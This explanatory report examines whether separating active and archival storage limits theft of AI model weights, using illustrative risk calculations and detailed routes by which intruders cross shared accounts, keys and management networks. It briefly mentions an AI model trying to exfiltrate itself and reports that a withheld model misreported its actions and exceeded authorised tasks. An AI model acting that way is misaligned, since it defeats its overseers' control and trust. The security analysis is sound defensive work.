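# Whether separating active and archival storage limits unauthorised release of AI model weights

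## What are active and archival storage, and what counts as release of weights?

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, describes them as what the model has learned. Anyone who has the files and knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers that the numbers fit into) can run the model on their own machines, without the restrictions the developer places on its customers.

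Developers keep many copies of a model's weights. Some are in active storage, where running systems can read them immediately for serving, training or research. Others are in archival storage, where no running system needs them and staff read them only on request. A developer can use different access controls, keys, networks or buildings for the two kinds of storage. This is called tier separation. The question is whether it makes weights less likely to reach someone the developer has not approved and, if so, which models it protects and against which attackers.

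### The weight file and its size

A weight file's size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists the team's largest model at 379 billion parameters and 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter.

RAND's study of securing model weights (2024) put the size of frontier models in the terabyte range, but had only an outside estimate for GPT-4. The leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so the best newer figure comes from an open release. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release to that date. A copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face takes up 1.56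 terabytes, in 96 files of mostly about 17 gigabytes each. Moonshot stores most of the parameters in four bits (half a byte) each; at two bytes each, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

RAND considers the large size of weight files an advantage for the defender, because large files are easier to monitor and harder to copy unnoticed. The advantage is limited, since a 1.56-terabyte file fits on a portable disk and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours.

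### Why nobody can recall a leaked copy

To run a stolen model, a thief needs computing power and the architecture as well as the weights file. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), and thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer's safeguards are a weak obstacle because many of them are built into the weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, an adversary can remove these by training the model further on relatively few examples, keep its full capabilities, and pass on the unrestricted version.

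The evidence on whether released weights can be recalled comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that once people have downloaded the files, the developer cannot retract the model and has no central point from which to observe how they use, adapt or redistribute it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, which a developer can patch or withdraw from service. Its open-weight example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A host can make such a model harder to find by no longer offering it, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. A stolen copy may start out in fewer hands, since a thief has reasons to keep it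 quiet, but the developer has no more control over it than over a published one.

Unauthorised release, then, means that weights reach anyone the developer has not approved, whether through outside theft, an insider's leak or an accident such as an upload to a public folder. Security specialists use the word exfiltration for moving data out of a protected system without permission, which is how most thefts would end. Several neighbouring cases fall outside the definition:

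- A developer that publishes its weights has approved everyone who downloads them. As RAND observes, securing particular copies has no value after that.
- A customer that runs the model on its own premises under contract is an approved holder, until it passes the files on.
- Someone who takes an encrypted file without its key holds nothing usable. The release happens when the key follows.
- Distillation, the training of a new model on another model's outputs, copies abilities without touching the weight file. RAND includes it among the ways to steal a model, and it may do a developer as much commercial harm as theft, but no weights leave the building.

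### The copies that one model leaves behind

*K2-Horizon* shows how copies of a model's weights accumulate, because the K2 Team published the intermediate stages of its work as well as the result. The team trained a model of nominally 375 billion parameters on 15.1 trillion tokens of text and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training or development. It averaged the last checkpoints of this run and trained the result in four further stages on more carefully chosen data. From the final checkpoint of those stages, it trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. It merged the five into a single model, which took a few minutes, and then trained that model again on demonstrations. Finally, it made quantized builds,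 which store each number in fewer bits so that the model runs on less hardware.

The published record of this model has 68 checkpoints, which would fill about 52 terabytes if each is as large as the final version. All of the K2 Team's checkpoints are public, but a closed developer that works in a similar way would accumulate a similar collection in private. It would also hold backups, perhaps some unreleased versions, and eventually the models it has withdrawn from service.

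| Copy | Does a running system need it? |
|---|---|
| Latest training checkpoint | Yes, while training lasts; the run restarts from it after a fault |
| Earlier training checkpoints | No, unless engineers want to average them, compare them or start a new branch |
| Research copies, including specialist versions | Yes during the experiment, seldom afterwards |
| Serving copies, including quantized builds | Yes, all the time |
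| Backups | No, until a working copy fails |
| Versions held back from release | Only if the developer's own staff use or study them |
| Retired models | No, unless the developer keeps some access open |

Serving copies are the most exposed of these. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts them with weights in training, which change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. To serve a model, a developer copies a finished checkpoint to many machines, often in data centres that belong to other companies. Each machine loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators (the chips that do the computation) when the service starts and keeps them there until it stops. Active storage therefore includes accelerator memory as well as disks.

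RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, deployment to the public through an interface, and deployment on a customer's premises. The weights are in use in all five. An archive, where weights are kept but not in use, is a sixth and is easy to overlook. Old checkpoints may not even be labelled as sensitive. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the standards that data centres commonly apply do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data.

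Retired models are the clearest candidates for an archive. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from the time of publication onward. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, while storing the files is cheap by comparison.

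A retired model can still have a copy in active storage, where a running system reads it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. Older models usually go offline, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes Opus 3 as an exception that Anthropic made because of the model's popularity, with no similar commitment for later models. A copy's tier depends on whether a system needs it, whatever the company calls the model's status.

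### Cheap storage and separate storage

Companies were sorting data into storage tiers to save money long before anyone worried about stolen weights. Files in daily use go on fast disks, files opened occasionally go on slower ones, and rarely used records go on tape or into a cloud provider's cheapest storage class, where retrieval can take hours. The tiers differ in price and speed, but the same administrator login may open both the tape and the fast disk. An intruder with that login would just wait longer for a file stored on tape.

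Tiering for security determines who can reach the file and what they must have to do so. It often coincides with tiering for cost, since a copy in a vault is both slow to fetch and hard to steal, so it is easy to mistake a cost-saving arrangement for a security measure. Separation can be ranked in four levels.

1. **A storage class in the same account.** The archive sits on cheaper media under the same administrators and the same credentials as the active copies. Whoever controls the account controls both.

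2. **A separate account with separate keys.** The archive has its own administrators, and a login to the active systems does not open it. The developer can add envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key, held in a different system, encrypts the first. A thief then has to break into two places. The developer can also require multiparty authorisation, a rule that two or more people must approve an action such as reading an archived model.

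3. **A separate network.** The machines that serve and train models have no ordinary connection to the archive, so a stolen login is of no use from where the intruder sits. One way to feed such an archive is through a data diode, a hardware link that lets data pass in one direction only: new copies go in and nothing comes out. The strictest form is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world.

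4. **Offline media in a vault.** The weights lie on tapes or disks that no machine is reading. Somebody has to walk in, take the right one and connect it to a computer.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for defence against the most capable states, describes an air-gapped network containing "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is confined to a single building and has a physical limit on how fast data can flow out. Any transfer too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The enclaves hold weights that are in use, for training and inference among other things, so the draft applies to live models the kind of isolation that most organisations would reserve for an archive. It acknowledges that the limits may make training across several sites infeasible. The limits are less of a problem for an archive, because its files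 aren't needed immediately.

### Who might take the weights

RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the attacker's resources, from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable states, and bases its security levels (SL1 to SL5) on these categories. The categories rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Three kinds of attacker matter most for storage.

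An outside criminal must first gain access by deceiving an employee, exploiting a software flaw or finding an exposed password. The aim is usually money, from selling the weights or from extortion.

Insiders start with access that the developer gave them. RAND puts them in the same category as crime syndicates because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment, and the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model as an insider if it tries to exfiltrate itself from the systems it runs on.

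A state intelligence service can do everything the others can, and also recruit staff, tamper with equipment before delivery or enter a building. For the top of this range, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND lists 38 routes by which attackers could get at model weights. One is through an additional, less secure copy of the data. An attacker who can reach such a copy doesn't need to breach the developer's main systems, however well guarded they are.

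### Three things that security can mean

Security engineers protect three properties of model weights. Confidentiality means only approved people and systems can read the weights. Integrity means nobody has altered the weights without permission, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour. Availability means those entitled to use the weights can get them when they need them.

Unauthorised release is a failure of confidentiality. RAND limits its study to that property, while Thiergart and colleagues also include integrity and availability as objectives. Archives have often been kept for availability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists restoring systems from air-gapped storage as a way to recover from a cyberattack without paying a ransom. Availability and confidentiality can conflict. For example, keeping a second copy of a model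 in another city protects against losing it in a fire, but also gives a thief another place to steal it from.

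## Which models can a separate archive protect?

A separate archive can lower the risk of theft only for a model that has no copy left in active storage. A thief needs only one copy and can choose the one that is easiest to reach. If a developer archives a copy of a model but still serves the model to customers, the archive doesn't make the model any harder to steal, because the copies on the serving machines are as exposed as before.

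### Adding up the copies

Suppose the chance that someone steals the first copy of a model within a year is p1, the second p2, and so on. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, meaning that success against one copy makes success against another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every copy survives the year is then the product of their separate chances of surviving, and the chance P that a thief gets at least one is the remainder:

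P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

Each additional copy raises P unless that copy is perfectly safe. P can never be lower than the largest single p, even if the thefts are not independent, because stealing the worst-guarded copy is enough for a release.

All probabilities and values in the worked examples below are illustrative. RAND asked its experts to score the feasibility of attacks from 1 to 5, and those scores cannot be converted into yearly rates. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 5% for the active store and 0.5% for the archive. Keeping an archived copy of a model that is still being served raises its chance of theft slightly, from 5% to 1 − 0.95 × 0.995, or 5.475%. Moving a retired model entirely to the archive lowers its chance from 5% to 0.5%.

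These yearly figures have to account for every attacker. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success grows when many attackers make attempts. By the same formula, an archive with a 0.5% chance of failing against any one attempt has a yearly risk of 4.9% if it faces ten independent attempts a year, about the same as the active store's. The risk also accumulates each year until the weights are deleted, which matters for Anthropic's open-ended promise to preserve its released models. Over twenty years, a model's chance of being stolen is about 9.5% at a yearly risk of 0.5%, and 64% at a yearly risk of 5%.

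### Copies the developer has lost track of

The formula assumes that the developer knows how many copies there are. RAND's list of attack routes includes additional, less secure copies. Some are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't invested in protecting them. Others are left over by accident and forgotten, such as training checkpoints or a copy that a researcher meant to delete.

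RAND's examples come from outside AI. Someone stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street with details of security patrols and camera locations on it. Several companies have thrown away hard drives without properly destroying the data. The Uber case matters most here, because the company kept backups of databases with user data separate from its production systems, but in a less secure environment, which attackers exploited. Companies may monitor a store less closely if few people use it.

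One forgotten copy can cancel the benefit of archiving. If a research server as exposed as the active store still holds one of the retired model's files, the risk rises from 0.5% to 5.475%, slightly more than before the developer built the archive.

A quantized build or a checkpoint from the last days of training gives a thief most of what the full model would. Archiving the late checkpoints of a model that is still being served therefore protects very little, since anyone who breaks into the serving machines gets nearly the same model. If the archive is less secure than those machines, archiving the checkpoints also makes it easier to steal something close to the served model.

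For its second security level, RAND advises centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, which it calls a prerequisite for many other forms of security. This removes factors from the product in the formula, but it also puts more of the developer's models in the same place.

### Ten models in two stores

To see what an archive does for a whole collection, take a developer with ten models, of which it serves two and has retired eight. At first all ten are in the active store, and an intruder who breaches a store takes everything in it. The chance of a breach is 5% a year, so the expected number of models lost is 10 × 0.05, or 0.50 a year. The developer then moves the eight retired models to the archive, deletes their active copies, and puts backup copies of the two served models in the archive too. With the same illustrative probabilities,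 there are four possible outcomes in a year:

| Stores breached | Chance | Models lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94.525% | 0 |
| Active store only | 4.975% | 2 |
| Archive only | 0.475% | 10 |
| Both | 0.025% | 10 |

The expected number of models lost falls from 0.50 to about 0.15 a year. The chance of losing at least one model rises from 5% to 5.475%, because there are now two stores and a breach of either releases at least one model. Leaving the served models out of the archive would reduce the expected loss to 0.14, but would not change the chance of losing at least one model.

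The relevant figure depends on the harm the developer fears. If each leaked model adds roughly the same amount of harm, the archive has removed about 70% of that harm. If the harm comes almost entirely from the first leak of a highly capable model, the archive has done nothing useful, because the two models most likely to cause that harm are still in the active store.

This comparison may understate the archive's benefit because it holds the active store's risk at 5%. Taking eight models out of service lets a developer shut down the software that ran them and withdraw the logins of staff who worked on them. RAND calls aggressive reduction of the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker could get in) the key theme of its third security level, and also recommends cutting the number of people with authorised access to weights. If these changes reduced the active store's risk from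 5% to 4.5%, the chance of losing at least one model would be slightly lower than before the move. That reduction is uncertain because the two models still in service need most of the same systems.

### One intruder in both stores

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that breaches of the two stores are independent. The same company runs both, often with the same staff, suppliers and software, and an intruder who has broken into the active store already has some access to the company's systems.

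An attacker could open both the active and archival stores by stealing one person's credentials if that person has "break glass" access to both. Such access is a way around the normal controls for emergencies, administration or legal compliance, and it may include all the relevant encryption keys. Experts interviewed by RAND said certain people may have it even in systems with several layers of access control and encryption. RAND was particularly worried about this route because some of the departments that hold such access, such as the legal department, are less technically skilled and easier to attack.

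How well a separate archive protects a model also depends on the attacker's resources. RAND judges that a modest set of defensive layers can work against an attacker with two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) but fail against one with fifty. A developer might therefore be right to treat its active and archival stores as nearly independent against a criminal gang, but not against a state.

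The calculation can include this with one more number, the share of successful intruders in the active store who go on to reach the archive. If that share is one half, a retired model has a 2.5% chance of theft through the active store and a 0.5% chance of theft by direct attack on the archive. The combined chance is 1 − 0.975 × 0.995, or about 3%, six times the figure under independence. The table gives results for other shares, also using illustrative figures.

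| Share of intruders who cross to the archive | Yearly risk to a retired model | Expected models lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| No separate archive | 5% | 0.50 |
| None | 0.5% | 0.15 |
| One in ten | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Half | 3.0% | 0.35 |
| All | 5.475% | 0.55 |

The risk to the served models stays at 5.475% whatever share of intruders cross from the active store into the archive, because an intruder who gets into the active store already has those models. For the retired models, as that share rises, it soon matters more than the archive's defences. When half cross, making the archive immune to direct attack would only reduce a retired model's risk from 3.0% to 2.5%. Reducing the share to one in ten, with the archive's defences unchanged, would reduce the risk to 1.0%. A developer with a limited budget would often do better to spend it on the boundary between the stores than on a stronger archive.

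### What old weights are worth to a thief

So far each model has counted equally, but a thief would prefer the newest. The argument that old weights are nearly worthless depends on how quickly free alternatives appear. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. A stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to exceed that of the model it was catching up with, gave a lag of six months.

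OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these scores do not show that Kimi K2.6 is better. However, someone who wanted GPT-5's general ability in May 2026 could legally download a comparable model. If a developer retires a model a year or more after launch, the public will usually have access to the weights of comparable models by then.

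The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot tune their models for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. That ratio would make the lag nearly eight months, although some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which are among the most likely reasons to steal a model. With these corrections, old weights would be worth stealing for perhaps most of a year rather than a few months, but still not indefinitely.

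If a retired model is worth a tenth of a served one, the archive in the example looks much less useful. Counting a served model as one unit, the ten models were worth 2.8 units, and the expected loss before the move was 0.14 units a year. After the move it is about 0.11, so the archive cuts the number of models lost by 70% but the value lost by only about 19%. If half of the intruders also reach the archive, the loss is 0.13 and the archive achieves very little. If the stores are independent and a retired model is worth less than about 2.6% of a served one, the archive does net harm, because the extra risk from the backup copies of the two served models outweighs the protection of the other eight.

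However, an archive may hold files that have no public equivalent, such as a checkpoint saved before safety training. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually happens late in its development, so an early checkpoint may have most of the finished model's knowledge but none of its refusals. This adds little for a skilled thief, who can train the safeguards out of a finished model, but it may matter more to someone who lacks the skill or computing power to do that.

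Old weights can also help a thief understand newer models, because they may reveal architecture that the developer has reused in the current one. The value of that information to a rival company does not depend on the old model's benchmark scores, so a four-month lag in capability does not measure it.

### Models held back from release

The most valuable model an archive can hold is one that the developer finished but decided not to release. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and its index includes only models with enough public benchmark results. A withheld model may therefore be further ahead of open models than the measured lag. If the developer withheld it because of what it could do, its theft may also cause the most harm.

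In the example, moving a withheld model (one that customers have never used) from the active store to the archive would reduce the expected loss by 0.045 units a year, even if the model were worth only as much as a served one. Archiving all eight retired models reduces it by 0.036. On these figures, a developer that could archive only one model would do best to choose the withheld one.

A model's weights are only as secure as their weakest copy, and another organisation may hold that copy. OpenAI said in an October 2023 post, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it did not distribute its proprietary and unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft. An archive at OpenAI would not have protected any copy that Microsoft held in active storage.

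A company may still be using a model it has not released. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, whereas "shelves" could mean that OpenAI had abandoned the model. The difference affects storage, because a company can archive an abandoned model the same day, but one that plans to correct a model's behaviour and release it later needs the weights for further training and testing, which require copies that running systems can read.

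It is unclear how much of that work was under way. According to The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A developer could archive the weights during such a pause, provided that researchers did not need to run the model to find out what had gone wrong. Archiving would also prevent a model with Astra's tendencies from taking unauthorised actions, since no machine would be running it. The developer would have to remove every active copy, including the checkpoints from which training would restart, and bring the weights back when work resumed.

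## What must be separate for the boundary to stop an intruder?

An active store and an archive can be in different places and still share user accounts, encryption keys, administrators, networks, backup software or machines. Anything they share may give an intruder in the active store a way into the archive. Suppose an intruder has stolen the login of an active-store administrator and wants a retired model whose weights are only in the archive. Whether the login is enough to reach those weights depends on which of the four levels of separation the developer has chosen and on what the two stores still share.

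### Accounts and permissions

With the least separation, the archive is a cheaper storage class in the same cloud account, which hardly changes who may read a file. Google Cloud describes a storage class as metadata attached to a file that affects the file's availability and pricing. Every class has the same security features and tools.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires files in its slower archive classes to be restored before anyone can read them, and AWS's *RestoreObject* lists a separate permission for this. The owner of the bucket (the container that holds the files) has the permission by default and can grant it to others. A developer can let its serving software read files but not restore them, so a thief with only that software's login could not open the archive. A thief with an administrator's login could normally grant themselves the missing permission.

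Retrieving an archived file can take anywhere from milliseconds to two days. AWS's *Understanding S3 Glacier storage classes for long-term data storage* describes a class with no noticeable wait, and Google Cloud offers one too. For AWS's slower classes, *Understanding archive retrieval options* explains that the requester can choose a retrieval speed, which affects the price. Microsoft offers the same choice for Azure's archive tier.

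| Storage class | Fastest retrieval | Slowest retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Glacier Instant Retrieval | Milliseconds | Milliseconds |
| AWS Glacier Flexible Retrieval | 1–5 minutes (files under 250 MB) | 5–12 hours |
| AWS Glacier Deep Archive | Within 12 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Google Cloud Archive | Milliseconds | Milliseconds |
| Azure archive tier (files under 10 GB) | Possibly under 1 hour | Up to 15 hours |

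Large files take longer to retrieve, but not much longer on AWS, which retrieves them at up to 300 megabytes per second. At that rate, a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) would take about an hour and a half, less than half the time an intruder would need to send it out over a one-gigabit connection. Azure can be much slower because Microsoft limits priority retrieval to 10 gibibytes an hour for each storage account. At that limit, the same model would take about six days.

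These waits help the developer only if somebody notices the request and can stop it. AWS can notify the owner when a restore starts or finishes, but an intruder with an administrator's login may be able to switch the notices off first. The restore creates a temporary copy, which lasts as many days as the requester specifies. The original stays in the archive, so there is no missing file for the owner to notice. At this level the stolen login is enough to take the retired model.

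### Encryption keys

A developer may point out that its archive is encrypted. Cloud storage commonly uses envelope encryption, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the procedure for customers who encrypt their own files. For model weights it would run as follows:

1. The developer's machine generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The machine sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts it with a second key, called the key-encryption key, and returns the result.
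3. The machine stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights and erases its plain copy of the data key.
4. To read the weights later, a machine sends the encrypted data key back to the key service.
5. The service checks that the caller has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights with the data key.

The key-encryption key never leaves the service, which does not receive the weights. Google's service accepts at most 64 kibibytes per request, so the weights would not fit. Google recommends generating a new data key each time data is written, so that a thief who captures one data key can decrypt only what that key encrypted.

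This protects against someone who steals a disk from the data centre or copies the encrypted files without access to the key service. It does not stop someone who has permission to request decryption, because the service decrypts the data key for them in step 5. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* explains that a user with the right permissions opens encrypted and unencrypted files in the same way, so the intruder may not notice the encryption. AWS has automatically encrypted every new upload to its S3 storage service since January 2023, and nearly any modern cloud archive is "encrypted at rest", including one that an intruder can read with the stolen login.

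Encryption protects the archive only if the people and systems that run the active store have no permission to decrypt archived files and no way to get it. On AWS, everyone needs explicit permission to use a key, even the account's root user (its most powerful login) and the person who created the key. However, according to AWS's *Examining the key policy*, a key's default policy lets the account's administrators control access to it through the account's ordinary permission settings, so an intruder who controls those settings can add a permission to decrypt.

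The developer can replace the default policy and name separate key administrators, who manage the key but may not use it. AWS warns that key administrators can change the policy to give themselves permission to use the key, so this adds only one step for an attacker. If the key is in the same account as the active store, an administrator who can reset other people's passwords could also log in as one of those people. Keeping the key in a separate account avoids both problems if nobody from the active store administers that account.

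A machine can put new models into the archive without having permission to take old ones out. In the AWS version of envelope encryption, the key service generates a data key and returns two copies, one plain and one encrypted. AWS's *Generate data keys* describes this as a separate operation from decrypting a stored data key, so a developer can allow machines in the active store to generate data keys but not to decrypt stored ones. An intruder on such a machine could steal a model while the machine was archiving it, because the weights and the plain data key are both there at that point, but could not decrypt anything archived earlier.

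The developer can also restrict which program receives the key. Confidential computing processes data in a protected region of a chip and keeps it encrypted to everything outside that region. AWS's *GenerateDataKey* describes how a program in such a region can send the key service an attestation document, which is evidence of what is running there, and receive the data key in a form that only that program can read. If the developer required attestation from an approved program for every decryption request, a stolen login alone would no longer produce a usable key. The intruder would have to either make the approved program release the weights or change the policy that requires attestation.

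### Administrators

At the second level of separation, the archive has its own account, which the stolen login does not open. The intruder therefore looks for a person or system that controls both accounts.

The boundary is easiest to cross when one employee administers both active and archival storage. Separate passwords are a weak defence if that employee uses the same laptop for both jobs, because an intruder who controls the laptop can wait until the employee logs in to the archive and then act through the open session. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, doesn't help once the employee has entered it. Archive work needs a separate machine and, preferably, a separate employee.

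Even if different people run the two accounts, a single system may control access to both. Many companies manage all staff logins in one directory, whose administrators can reset a password or add a person to a group with access to the archive. Cloud customers also commonly place their accounts under one parent account for billing and security settings, and the parent's administrators may be able to enter the accounts below it. If an intruder steals the login of someone who runs the directory or the parent account, keeping the archive in a separate account may delay the attack by only a few minutes.

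A permission that the developer granted for convenience can also connect the two stores. Suppose the archive account allows the active account to decrypt its files, so that engineers can restore a backup without asking the archive's staff. AWS notes that administrators in an outside account with such permission can delegate it to their own users. The active account's administrators, including the intruder logged in as one of them, can then choose who may decrypt the archive's files.

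The way AI data centres are managed makes it likely that active and archival storage will share management logins. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management. The storage zone has several tiers, but a single management zone serves the whole data centre. This zone is based on a supercomputer design, in which it configures machines, allocates storage and controls user identities. A developer that followed this design could put its archive on separate disks in a separate tier and still leave the archive and the active storage under the same management logins.

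If active and archival storage have separate accounts, keys and administrators, and no directory or parent account reaches both, a stolen login for active storage does not open the archive. The intruder then has to attack the archive itself, which is still reachable over the network.

### Networks

On a shared network, an intruder can send requests to the archive's servers without a login. The intruder can look for open services, try passwords stolen elsewhere, or exploit a flaw in the archive's software that lets them in without a password. Separate accounts therefore protect mainly against stolen logins. A separate network also makes software flaws much harder to exploit, because the intruder can't reach the software. A separate network matters most against attackers who, according to RAND, can exploit dozens of unknown flaws.

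At the third level, an intruder with a valid archive password couldn't immediately use it, because they would have no connection over which to enter it. A serving system could hardly be isolated like this. RAND observes that customers usually need models to be available online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. An archive doesn't serve customers, so it doesn't have this constraint.

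A firewall provides less separation than this because it blocks most traffic between two networks but still allows some. If the active store's administrators also manage the firewall, the intruder can change its rules to open a path.

Servers may also have a second, easily overlooked network connection. According to Guo and Tomlinson, computing and storage servers in AI data centres contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. These controllers run independently of the server's operating system and connect to the management zone over a separate network. They can change how a server starts up and update its firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Researchers have found flaws in them that allow full remote access or let an attacker move from the controller to the server.

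If the archive's controllers share a management network with those of the active store, an intruder who gets into that network can attack the archive from beneath its operating system, and the archive's passwords and firewall may not prevent this. An isolated archive therefore needs its own management network, or staff who maintain its servers in person.

With both connections removed, the intruder has an opportunity only when data or equipment crosses the gap, such as when staff add a new model or retrieve an old one. The stolen login could still help then, because the intruder might use it to prepare a file that staff will carry across, or to request a model in the administrator's name.

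### Backup software

A backup system needs permission to read the files it copies, so a system that backs up both stores holds credentials for both. An intruder who takes over its central server can then read archived models without logging in to the archive. The backup copies are also outside the two stores, under the backup system's own access rules. The network connection that the developer opens for the nightly backup may also be the only link between an archive and the rest of the company.

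In a separate catalogue of security controls for AI, RAND recommends regular backups of model weights, kept in secure locations, as a defence against model theft. Secure storage is sensible, but a backup is one more copy to guard and doesn't itself make theft harder.

The developer can avoid much of the problem by encrypting archived weights before the backup software receives them. The software can copy an encrypted file without the data key, so an intruder who controls the software gets files that only the archive's key service can open. This protection fails if the backup system also holds a copy of the key service's data, because the intruder then gets both the encrypted files and the keys.

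### Machines and buildings

The active and archival stores can also share physical computers. Cloud providers and large companies divide one server into several virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker may break out of a virtual machine and reach the host computer or the memory of other virtual machines on it. If one of those machines runs the archive's key service or file server, an intruder in the active store may get archived weights or keys without crossing any network. An archive for valuable models should have its own hardware, including the machines on which staff restore files.

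Keeping the serving machines and the archive in the same building gives little help to a remote intruder, but it helps an insider, a contractor or a burglar because one badge may open both rooms. If they are in separate buildings with separate guards and access lists, such a person has to arrange a second entry.

At the fourth level, an intruder with a stolen login can't read a tape on a shelf in the vault. But they may find a list of what the vault contains, request a particular tape in the administrator's name, or wait until staff load one for a legitimate reason. If staff load the tape on a machine in the active store, the intruder can copy the weights because they already have access to that machine.

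Offline media are easier for a person to carry away. A common LTO-9 tape cartridge holds 18 terabytes, enough for eleven models the size of Kimi K3, and fits in a coat pocket. The developer therefore has to encrypt the tapes and keep the keys elsewhere, so that a thief in the vault gets only encrypted files. The keys need as much separation as the tapes, because an administrator with both the vault code and permission to decrypt could take everything in the vault without outside help.

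### Splitting a key among several people

A developer can use secret sharing to make sure that no single person has the key to the archive. Secret sharing splits the key into n shares, so that any k of the holders can together rebuild it and fewer than k learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Take a key of 7, three holders and a rule that any two of them can rebuild it. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 11, which means that every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The developer picks a random number from 0 to 10, here 4, and forms the line

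f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 11).

The key is the value of the line at x = 0. Each holder gets the value at another point:

- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 11, which leaves 0.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 15, which leaves 4.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 19, which leaves 8.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find its value at zero. Holders 1 and 2 see that the line rises by 4 when x rises by 1. They subtract 4 from holder 1's share to get 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope and subtract it twice from holder 2's share to get 4 − 8 = −4, which is also 7. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 8 over two steps, so they also find a slope of 4 and a value of 7.

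A single share reveals nothing about the key. Holder 2 knows that the line passes through 4 at x = 2, but every possible key has exactly one slope that fits. If the key were 0, the slope would be 2. If the key were 1, the slope would be 7, because 1 + 2 × 7 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Since the developer chose the slope at random, all eleven keys remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power would help holder 2 choose between them.

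In practice the key is a number hundreds of bits long and the developer uses a correspondingly large prime number in place of 11. To require k holders instead of two, the developer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where s is the key, p is the prime and the other coefficients are random. It takes k points to determine such a curve.

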